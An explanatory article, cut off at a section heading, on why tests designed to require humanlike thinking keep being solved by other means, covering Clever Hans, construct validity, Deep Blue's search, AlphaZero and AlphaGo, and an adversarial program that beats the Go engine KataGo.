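# Why tests designed to require human thinking keep being solved by other methods

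## Tests meant to require human thinking

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have compared machines with people by giving both the same tasks. They often chose tasks that they believed required thinking roughly as a person does. Machines then did many of these tasks in other ways, such as trying millions of possibilities or using clues that the designers had left in by accident. The main cases are chess, the board game Go, conversation and pronoun puzzles, tests of logical inference and visual matrices, the first set of ARC-AGI grid puzzles, the two harder sets that followed it, and competition mathematics. Some of the winning systems, however, had learned something close to the ability that the designers meant to test.

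One inference runs through all of them. People need some ability X to do a task T; a machine does T; so the machine has X. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of the field, more or less made this the definition of AI in 1968, when he called it the science of getting machines to do "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, treats Minsky's line as the best illustration of a habit that still shapes how researchers judge their systems. (François Chollet also designed the ARC-AGI puzzles.)

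The first premise is a fact about people, but the conclusion requires that anything that does T has X, which watching people cannot establish. Chollet gives the example of chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong human player must have learned it, using a general capacity to learn that would have served for many other skills too. Chess skill is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a person. But a chess program may have got its skill from its programmers, in which case the intelligence on display is mostly theirs. Similarly, someone who multiplies eight-digit numbers in their head has an exceptional memory and great concentration, but a pocket calculator can do the same multiplication without either.

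Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticize a closely related argument. Some neuroscientists infer that a model does what humans do because its output matches human behaviour or brain activity. Guest and Martin point out that if a model does what humans do, its output should match human data, but that inferring the reverse is a fallacy, which logicians call affirming the consequent. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Guest and Martin give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and both tell the time, though one contains clockwork and the other a microchip, so knowing how one works doesn't reveal how the other does. They add that a model might in fact work exactly as a person does, but that the match alone isn't enough to conclude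 this.

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), tests built around human cognition still support conclusions about an ability, given plausible assumptions about the mechanisms behind human performance. An examiner who sets a pupil twenty algebra problems can safely assume that the pupil has not memorised a million worked solutions, but has to check this for a machine. How much a pass should raise confidence that the machine has the ability depends on how likely it was to pass without it.

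### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), for example, is a widely used benchmark with some 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The target ability is what the designers want to measure, as distinct from the score. For MMLU, it is roughly understanding across many subjects. In *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, Ananya quotes a warning from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that beating humans on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it claims to.

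Performance is the observed score, and competence is the general ability that people take the score to indicate. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains that he needed it because a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". A score can be higher or lower than competence warrants. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the examples of a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails because of nerves.

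Tests can also fail by missing an ability that is there, and these failures are easy to overlook. Firestone describes how infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, which suggests that they expected it to fall. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar result with language models. Researchers asked models which of two sentences was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and separately measured the probability the models assigned to each sentence. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did.

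When a system scores well without the target ability, the score usually comes from brute-force search, scale or a shortcut. Brute-force search means trying very many candidate moves, programs or answers and keeping those that pass a check, like a thief who opens a bicycle lock by trying all 10,000 codes. Scale means gains from more training data, larger models or more computation, without a method designed for the task. For example, a translation program might improve because its makers train the same design on ten times as much text. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the test but fails where the target ability would succeed. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* cites a system that learned to recognise malignant skin cancers in photographs partly by looking for a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

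Of these ways to pass a test, only the shortcut is defective by definition. The thief's method opens every lock of that kind, and a system that learns from ten times as much text may well acquire the ability being tested. Much of the argument about particular machines is over which of these descriptions fits.

### Clever Hans

The standard example of a shortcut is Hans, a horse in Berlin who in 1904 answered questions by tapping with his forefoot. He appeared to add and divide, spell words, read the calendar and name musical notes. Thousands of people watched him, including professional trainers, and nobody could find a signal. Hans even answered strangers while his owner, von Osten, was away. In September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for deliberate tricks and reported that there were none. Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, although the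 commission had not addressed that question.

The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began a proper investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the main control, which was to ask the horse questions whose answers nobody present knew. In one test, Pfungst held up cards with numerals on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in 8% of 49 trials when only Hans could see the card. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 problems right. When the men repeated each problem knowing the answer, he got 29 right.

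So the answers were coming from the people. To find out how, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of the questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he certainly could not. An earlier series of 108 trials used smaller blinders, and in 39 of them Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had managed to peek. Hans got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted such trials as blind, so the weak control made it look as though Hans did not need to see anyone.

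Hans was responding to the questioner's posture. Anyone who asked him a question leaned forward slightly to watch his foot, and Hans started tapping. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners didn't know they were doing this. Once Pfungst knew the signal, he could produce any answer he liked. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until 20, Hans tapped 20. If he stooped to write a note without asking a question, Hans began to tap.

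In this demonstration, Hans failed when he was given the problem without the cue. He might still have been able to count, since the odd conditions might have upset him. Supplying the cue without the problem, or with the wrong number, ruled out that explanation. Hans did have a remarkable ability unrelated to arithmetic, which was to react within about a third of a second to movements that a circus manager had missed.

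### How designers try to force the intended method

Modern test designers know that their tests might be solved by other methods, and they try to prevent it. The most obvious way is to use new questions, which a system cannot answer from memory. But it is hard to guarantee that a question is new to a language model, because developers train these models on text from much of the public web, which includes published benchmarks. Ananya notes that OpenAI acknowledged finding portions of two benchmarks in the training data of GPT-4, its 2023 model. One response is to alter a familiar task, for example by using addition in base nine or letter puzzles in a shuffled alphabet. But the alteration can add a separate difficulty. One group of researchers found that models did worse with shuffled alphabets and concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Another group replied that the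 shuffled version also required counting letter positions, which the models did badly for unrelated reasons. Millière and Rathkopf, who recount the exchange, think the counting could explain the worse results.

The usual defence against scale is to give few examples. Chollet argues that developers with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can reach any level of skill at a known task, so the score no longer measures how well the system generalises. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1) therefore shows only a handful of worked examples. The puzzles are also meant to require only core knowledge priors, the basic notions thought to be innate in humans, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and agents with goals.

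Withholding some tasks from developers in a private test set keeps those tasks new to them after a test is published. Chollet published 800 of ARC's original 1,000 tasks and held back the rest, according to Beger, Yi and colleagues (2026) in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Secrecy stops anyone from learning the answers in advance, but a system can still exploit clues shared by the public and private tasks, so designers also have to find and remove those clues. WinoGrande, a 2019 benchmark of more than 43,000 sentences meant to require common sense, came with an algorithm for filtering out items that could be solved through word associations alone.

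Designers also collect human baselines, the scores of people on the same tasks. A baseline shows that the tasks are solvable and allows a comparison with the machine's score, but only if the people and the machine took the same test. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that accurate claims about algorithms depend on measuring human performance rigorously. In one comparison, people did better than language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better. Critics can also overestimate human performance without running any experiment. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring other minds against an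 inflated idea of what humans can do.

Each defence on this list makes a known workaround harder, but none ensures that a solver uses a particular method, so workarounds that nobody has thought of remain possible.

### Two opposite complaints

When a machine passes such a test by a non-human method, one group of critics says it lacks the ability the test was meant to measure. Their objection is reasonable, because people cared about chess or sentence puzzles as signs of the many other abilities that accompany those skills in humans, and a machine can have the skills without the other abilities. Chollet even argues that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn new skills across a broad range.

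Objecting to a solution only because its method differs from a human's goes too far. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake "mechanistic chauvinism". A giant table of memorised sums isn't competent at addition, because it doesn't contain the answer to any other sum. A network that has learned a general procedure for adding is competent, they argue, even if no human adds that way. This seems right about addition, but the argument is less decisive when a test's designers wanted humanlike reasoning in particular. Beger and colleagues argue that people who work alongside AI systems have reason to care whether the systems use concepts that humans share, and a correct answer alone can't show that.

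The opposite complaint is that whenever a machine manages a task, critics declare that the task never took intelligence. This is called the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a "chorus of critics" who greeted each advance by saying "that's not thinking". The best-known slogan for the effect, by the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is usually quoted as a joke about artificial intelligence. Tesler's *CV*, which includes his own sayings, gives the wording of about 1970 as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was referring to people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who must therefore find another name for whatever a machine or an animal can do.

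Some experimental evidence suggests that people change their criteria in this way, but it supports only half of the charge. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin describe four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants. Those who had read about advances in AI rated traits such as humour, beliefs and personality as more essential to being human than other participants did. They did not rate logic, memory or language, the traits they thought AI shared, as less essential. The participants were also members of the public judging what makes someone human, which is a different task from a researcher judging what a test has measured.

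Chollet replies to McCorduck that critics have not changed their standard. He argues that inferring intelligence from skill was only ever sound for people, so critics who refuse to do so for machines are correcting an old mistake. This is a fair defence of some critics, but anyone can use it after any result, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that critics can err too. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this kind of error anthropodenial, which covers both dismissing a capacity because it looks unlike the human version and holding machines to standards that people would not meet.

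Pfungst's method avoids both errors. He reasoned that if head movements were guiding Hans, they had to accompany every correct answer, they had to be missing or mistimed when Hans went wrong, and anyone who knew the signals had to be able to control him. He then checked whether these things were true. A critic of a machine can do the same by saying beforehand which changes to the questions should make it fail.

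## Chess: beaten by searching millions of positions

For decades the best-known test of machine thought was beating a strong human at chess. Chess has no fixed list of questions, so it isn't quite a benchmark, but the result of a game is indisputable. In *An Example of Human Chess Play*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, attributed the game's appeal to its Western reputation as "a pure contest of intellect". In 1958, they and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

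Hackett, in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, traces this to Newell, Shaw and Simon's belief that a task dictates how complex any system that performs it must be. If so, anything that plays good chess needs roughly the machinery that people need. But their 1958 paper also considered that there might be a trick, a device as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg, perhaps very simple and extremely effective. They thought such a device would be worth having but would explain nothing about people, and they saw no sign of one. They had noticed that good chess might not require human-like machinery, but they misjudged how much that would matter.

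In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) wrote that people generally think skilful chess requires thinking. He argued that a machine that played well would therefore force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'", but he did not say which they should do.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. The programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and one might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls that this seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he admits that hindsight may be deceiving him. Simon,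 by contrast, had said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

### How strong players choose a move

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, himself an international chess player, studied how players think. Between 1938 and 1943 he showed them unfamiliar positions from real games and asked them to think aloud until they had chosen a move. His subjects included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

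In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, de Groot (1965) compared how five grandmasters and five experts (strong players below master level) chose a move in the same position. The longest line each player calculated averaged 6.8 half-moves (moves by one side) for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the experts, although many people assume that masters win by looking further ahead. The grandmasters mentioned about 35 possible moves in all and the experts about 31. But four of the five grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won, while all five experts missed the win. De Groot concluded that the grandmasters saw almost at once what the position was about, so they calculated the lines that mattered without calculating more than the experts did.

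De Groot tested this idea in 1944 by showing players a position for a few seconds and then asking them to reconstruct it. Over fourteen positions, Euwe earned 93% of the available points, as did de Groot, who took part as the master. The expert earned 68% and a weaker player 51%.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the experiment and tested whether masters simply have better memories. After five seconds with a position from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, their master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, a good amateur about eight and a beginner about four. When they scattered the same numbers of pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions. Chase and Simon inferred that a master remembers familiar groups of four or five related pieces, which they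 called chunks, and that the same fast recognition brings good moves to mind.

They tested only three players, and later experiments did find a small advantage for masters on random boards. Psychologists have also disputed how much of a master's strength is recognition and how much is calculation. Dennis Holding, for instance, argued for search, general knowledge and evaluation, partly because chess computers work that way. Inferring how people play from how machines play is no safer than inferring the reverse. Still, nobody doubts that strong players examine very few positions. Shannon cites a session from de Groot's work in which a master examined a total of 44.

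### Two strategies for a machine

A computer could in principle play perfectly by following every line to the end of the game, but Shannon showed that there are far too many lines to check. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

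The program therefore has to stop early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon proposed an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. His example counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The score is White's total minus Black's. If White has an extra rook, Black has an extra knight and everything else is equal, the position is worth +2.

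He then described two ways to decide which positions to evaluate. A type A program examines every line to a fixed depth. A type B program discards moves that look pointless and follows the forceful ones, such as checks and captures, until the position settles down. If it stopped just after White captured a queen, it would count White as a queen ahead, even if Black were about to take White's queen in return.

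Shannon preferred type B. Looking three moves ahead for each side meant evaluating about a billion positions, so even at a microsecond each, a type A program would take over 16 minutes per move and still play badly. But he wanted programmers to suit the strategy to the machine rather than copy people for the sake of it. Computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognising things, so he wrote that they should make "more use of brutal calculation than humans".

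### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Both types choose a move by minimax, which assumes that each side will do the best it can. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The table gives the value of each resulting position to White. The lowest number in each row comes from an example of Shannon's, and the others are invented to fill in the table.

| White's move | Black's first reply | Black's second reply | Black's third reply | Value of the move |
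|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +2 | +5 | −7 |
| C | −6 | 0 | +9 | −6 |

Black wants the score to be low, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest number in its row. White wants the score to be high, so White picks the move whose lowest number is highest, which is A. Move C would give White +9 if Black blundered, but minimax assumes that Black will play the best reply. To look further ahead, the program starts with the most distant positions and works backwards, taking the lowest value wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

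Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer while evaluating fewer positions. After the program evaluates all three replies to A, White is guaranteed at least +1. The first reply to B gives −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or lower whatever the other two replies are worth, so B cannot be better than A and the program skips the rest of the row. The same happens with C, so the program evaluates only five of the nine positions. Alpha is the best score that White can already guarantee, and beta is the lowest score to which Black can already hold White. Unlike a type B program, which may discard a good move because it looks bad, alpha-beta skips only lines that cannot change the decision.

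How much pruning helps depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had examined White's worst move and Black's worst replies first, it would have had to evaluate all nine positions. At 35 legal moves per position, a common modern estimate, six half-moves produce 35<sup>6</sup> lines, or about 1.8 billion. With the best possible order, pruning cuts this to 35<sup>3</sup> + 35<sup>3</sup> − 1, or 85,749. The program needs only one strong reply to reject a bad move, so it has to consider every option at only about half of the levels. The same amount of computation can therefore search about twice as deep.

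No program can know the best order in advance, because then it wouldn't need to search. But simple tricks get fairly close, such as trying captures first, or starting with whichever move looked best in a shallower search. Several people invented alpha-beta independently, including Newell and Simon, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. They were among the researchers who had hoped that chess would lead them to the core of human intellect, but alpha-beta helped programs play chess well without reaching it.

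For a while programmers followed Shannon's advice and wrote selective programs. Then in 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University, whose selective program was already the American computer champion, rewrote it to examine every move. The selection step had been unreliable, as Shannon had warned, because a move that gives away a piece often looks terrible but is very strong. Computers were also getting faster every year, and a program that examines every move gets stronger on a faster computer without any new ideas about chess.

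### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue took this approach further than any earlier machine. In 1996 it lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 4–2. Its engineers then rebuilt it, and in May 1997 it won the rematch 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

*Deep Blue*, a 2002 paper by the machine's builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, describes a supercomputer with 30 nodes and 480 special-purpose chess chips. Each chip could generate moves, evaluate positions and search the last few levels of a search by itself. Published speeds vary. Slides about the chip from the Hot Chips engineering conference give an average of 200 million positions a second, and The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013) gives a peak of 330 million. Campbell and his colleagues measured 126 million a second over the longer searches of the 1997 match.

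At that rate, Deep Blue could search about 23 billion positions in three minutes. With 35 moves per position, that is too few to look seven half-moves ahead without pruning, but enough to look twelve ahead with perfect pruning. Its builders reported a depth of about twelve, with much deeper searches along forcing lines. According to The Dish, Kasparov could evaluate a few dozen positions before he had to move. If he examined 44, like de Groot's master, Deep Blue examined about 500 million times as many.

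Deep Blue combined its search with chess knowledge, much of it supplied by people. Its evaluation function contained about 8,000 features of a position, and the team set most of their weights by hand, with help from grandmasters. The Hot Chips slides describe a plan to include every evaluation term from the chess books and then add terms for every known weakness of computers. The grandmasters also prepared a library of openings. This reliance on human knowledge fits Chollet's point that a chess program may display the intelligence of its programmers.

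Hackett goes further and calls a chess computer "a human playing chess, albeit at a distance in time and space". This seems too strong, since none of Deep Blue's builders could have beaten Kasparov. Shannon had already pointed out that a designer could in principle work out by hand each move the program would make, and so play just as well, but it would take far too long. Given equal time, the machine might well beat its designer. People supplied Deep Blue's chess knowledge, but it would have lost without its speed.

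*The game of chess* (Simon and Schaeffer, 1992) had offered an explanation, five years before the rematch, for how two such different players could be so evenly matched. The difficulty of chess is computational, and every player has a limited amount of computation. A player can use a lot of it on a few lines or a little on each of very many, and neither approach comes close to exhausting the game. Kasparov and Deep Blue were at opposite ends of this range.

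### What people concluded from the match

Hofstadter's prediction had failed, because Deep Blue could beat the best player in the world but do nothing else, not even play draughts. He had already changed his mind about chess, taking the second of Shannon's two options. When Deep Blue won a single game in the 1996 match, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

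This is partly the AI effect, because Hofstadter took chess off his list of things that need intelligence only after a machine had won. But he also had a more lasting complaint, that Deep Blue doesn't explain how people play or how Kasparov understands a chessboard. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?", he says in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. De Groot's figures support him, because a player who finds the right move after looking at 44 positions cannot be doing what Deep Blue did.

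John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", blamed the researchers. A Soviet colleague, Alexander Kronrod, had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use because it is cheap and breeds quickly. In "AI as Sport", a 1997 review in *Science*, McCarthy complained that the field had behaved like geneticists who breed racing flies, which would produce some science but mainly very fast flies. He wanted researchers to use chess to study the mechanisms of intelligence, and he thought that machines' need for many millions of times as much computation as a person showed how little researchers understood. In another remark, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, he noted that chess programs "rely on the limited effective branching" of the game, meaning that they work because pruning leaves few enough moves to search.

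McCarthy's complaint fairly describes what the competitions rewarded, but it doesn't show that Deep Blue was bad at chess or had cheated. Hans the horse failed as soon as Pfungst took away the cue, and no similar change to the position would have made Deep Blue fail. Scattering the pieces at random, which wiped out the master's advantage in Chase and Simon's memory test, would barely affect a search, although the hand-tuned evaluation might suit such positions less well. If the rules changed so that knights moved differently, a grandmaster could play a decent game within minutes, whereas Deep Blue's engineers had built the moves of the pieces into its chips. Deep Blue was competent at chess but lacked the general learning ability that chess skill indicates in a person.

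Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, similarly argues that people had reduced playing chess to the much simpler problem of traversing a tree of moves, which the machine then solved. Like Guest and Martin, he warns that success doesn't reveal the method behind it. Deep Blue's victory showed neither that it thought like Kasparov nor that every later chess machine would win the way Deep Blue had.

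### Programs that learned to judge positions

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated who would win from a given position and suggested promising moves, and a search then concentrated on those. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, by 155 wins to 6, with the rest drawn. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero's method is much closer to Shannon's type B, except that the program learned how to select moves instead of following a rule someone had written.

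In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues investigated what AlphaZero's neural network had learned. They chose concepts that people use, such as the balance of material, king safety and the mobility of the pieces, mostly as defined in Stockfish's evaluation function. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to calculate the concept from the activity inside the network. If a simple formula succeeds, the network has already done most of the computation needed to extract the concept. They repeated this at different layers and stages of training. The probes could calculate many of the concepts, and their accuracy improved as the network trained, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The network had also learned roughly the same piece values that beginners are taught.

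A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network might not use it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2025 *PNAS* paper by Lisa Schut and colleagues, provides a different kind of evidence. They searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that were missing from human games, and kept only those they could teach to another network by example. Then they gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four did better than they had on the first set. The sample was very small, and some of the gain may have come from practice. But it is hard to imagine grandmasters learning concepts from Deep Blue in this way, because its best moves often had no explanation beyond the billions of positions it had searched.

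AlphaZero still searched 60,000 positions a second, far more than any person could. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind asked how much of this search was necessary, in a paper first called *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They used Stockfish to score the possible moves in positions from 10 million human games, which gave about 15 billion scored moves. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the scores. To play, the network scores each legal move in the current position and picks the best, without trying out any replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast online games.

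Sceptics can reasonably say that the network still relies on search, because it compresses the results of the searches Stockfish ran to produce the training scores. Yet it couldn't have memorised the answers, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. The network must generalise, and another 2024 study suggests how it might do so. Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with its search switched off. In positions with one clear best line, a probe of the network's internal activity could predict the right move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Disturbing that activity at the square where a future move would land affected the choice of the current move much more than disturbing it at most other squares, so the network was using this information. It seems to have learned to look ahead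 a little by itself.

Hofstadter's conclusion that chess doesn't require thought was right about Deep Blue but too broad for chess machines in general. The later networks acquired something like the trained eye that de Groot found in his grandmasters, and other programs have adopted the approach, including Stockfish, which has evaluated positions with a small neural network since 2020. The networks resemble human players less in how they learn. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to learn chess, which would take a person about 12,000 years at ten games a day, and the trained network could play only chess.

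## Go: learned judgement joined to search

After Deep Blue's victory, people who believed that some games require real thought turned to Go, an ancient Chinese game. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In July 1997, the New York Times article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* called Deep Blue's fast, blind searching powerless against the intricacies of Go. The astrophysicist and Go fan Piet Hut told the newspaper that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at the game. According to Smithsonian Magazine, critics of Deep Blue called Go the true test of AI because it seemed to involve intuition and a sense of beauty.

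In Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002), David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading Go programs, says that a strong Go program would teach researchers more about making computers think like people than a strong chess program would.

One reason for this confidence was that a typical Go position offers about 250 moves, compared with 35 in chess. In three minutes, a machine as fast as Deep Blue could look about eight half-moves ahead in Go with perfect alpha-beta pruning, compared with twelve in chess. A game of Go often lasts more than 200 half-moves.

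The greater difficulty was working out who was ahead. A chess program can start by counting pieces, but all stones in Go are alike, and what a stone is worth depends on whether its group survives. A group is a set of connected stones of one colour, and the opponent captures it by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. A group that encloses two separate holes, called eyes, is alive, meaning permanently safe, because the opponent can never fill both. Long before a group has two eyes, strong players can often tell whether it will live, but they find it hard to say how. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu, a programmer and strong amateur, describes his own play as mostly snap pattern recognition, with some calculation.

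### Monte Carlo tree search

Nobody managed to write a good formula for judging Go positions, but a finished game is easy to score. So in the 2000s programmers began writing programs that judge a position by playing many games from it to the end with random or nearly random moves. If White wins 620 out of 1,000, White is probably ahead.

Random players make terrible moves, so the estimate is crude. Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, improves it by playing most of the games from the most promising moves. The program keeps a tree of the positions it has examined. In each cycle, it starts at the current position and follows promising moves through the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't seen. It adds that position to the tree, plays a random game from there, and updates the average result of every move along the path. The program visits good moves more often,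 which makes their averages more reliable.

According to Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown*, a new algorithm could challenge strong human players by about 2007. Progress on the full board was slower. In 2014 Crazy Stone, Coulom's program, won one game without a handicap against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a leading German amateur, but lost the match.

### AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo, which added two neural networks to this search. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind trained the value network on the results of self-play games to estimate who will win. Even without search, the networks played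 about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of random games.

The policy network reduces the number of moves worth considering, and the value network reduces the need to play games out to the end. The search combines them through the rule for choosing which move to explore next. Each move gets a score equal to its estimated value plus a bonus, and the program explores the move with the highest score. In a common version of the rule, the bonus is

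probability from the policy network × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move),

usually multiplied by a constant that controls how much the program explores. Suppose that the constant is 1, that a position has three possible moves, and that the program has made 100 visits so far.

| Move | Estimated chance of winning | Policy network's probability | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
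| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 79 | 0.075 | 0.675 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 19 | 0.175 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.567 |

A looks best so far, but the program explores B because B is nearly as good and has had far fewer visits. B's bonus shrinks as it is visited, so if its estimate stays at 0.55, the program goes back to A after nine more visits. If those visits show that B is stronger than it looked, its estimate rises and the program keeps visiting it. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

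In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. No program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go before, and Silver and colleagues note that this had been thought at least a decade away. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Its move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators. According to DeepMind, the policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000, so AlphaGo chose it because the rest of the search rated it much more highly than the policy network had.

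AlphaGo had learned from human games, so one could still attribute its judgement to people, as one could attribute Deep Blue's to grandmasters. In October 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, DeepMind revealed a version trained only through self-play. It beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. Self-play training works because the network plays better with search than without it. The program plays itself using search, and DeepMind trains the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

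The *Times* was right that Deep Blue's approach would not succeed at Go, but success took nineteen years rather than Hut's hundred, because programs learned to judge positions instead of relying on hand-written rules. Fotland's remark has held up better. A network that quickly suggests a few good moves does roughly what Wu says his own pattern recognition does.

### An opponent that plays badly and wins

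Wu also created KataGo, which he released in 2019. It uses the same general method as the self-play version of AlphaGo, and became the strongest Go program that anyone could download. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it.

The adversary learned much as KataGo had, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It played randomly at first, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as it improved.

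The first successful adversary won on a technicality by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo searched very little, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it. The researchers added the restriction and trained a new adversary.

The new adversary wins by placing a small group of stones in KataGo's area and letting KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones link up into a ring, which the adversary surrounds from outside and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

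The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo used its network without search. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It won 82% of 50 games at a million positions per move and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search therefore helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence.

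The adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it convincingly, according to the project's page *Human games*. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, which is a lot for such a specialised program. This could suggest that it had found an obscure sequence of moves that only a computer could discover or use.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, ruled this out. He studied the adversary's games, then used the same strategy without a computer's help against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and won more than 90% of his games. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat almost anyone. By comparison, the champion Shin Jin-seo had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in 2026, in what seems to have been ordinary play. Pelrine and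 other players also used the ring strategy to beat several other leading programs.

### Why rings cause trouble

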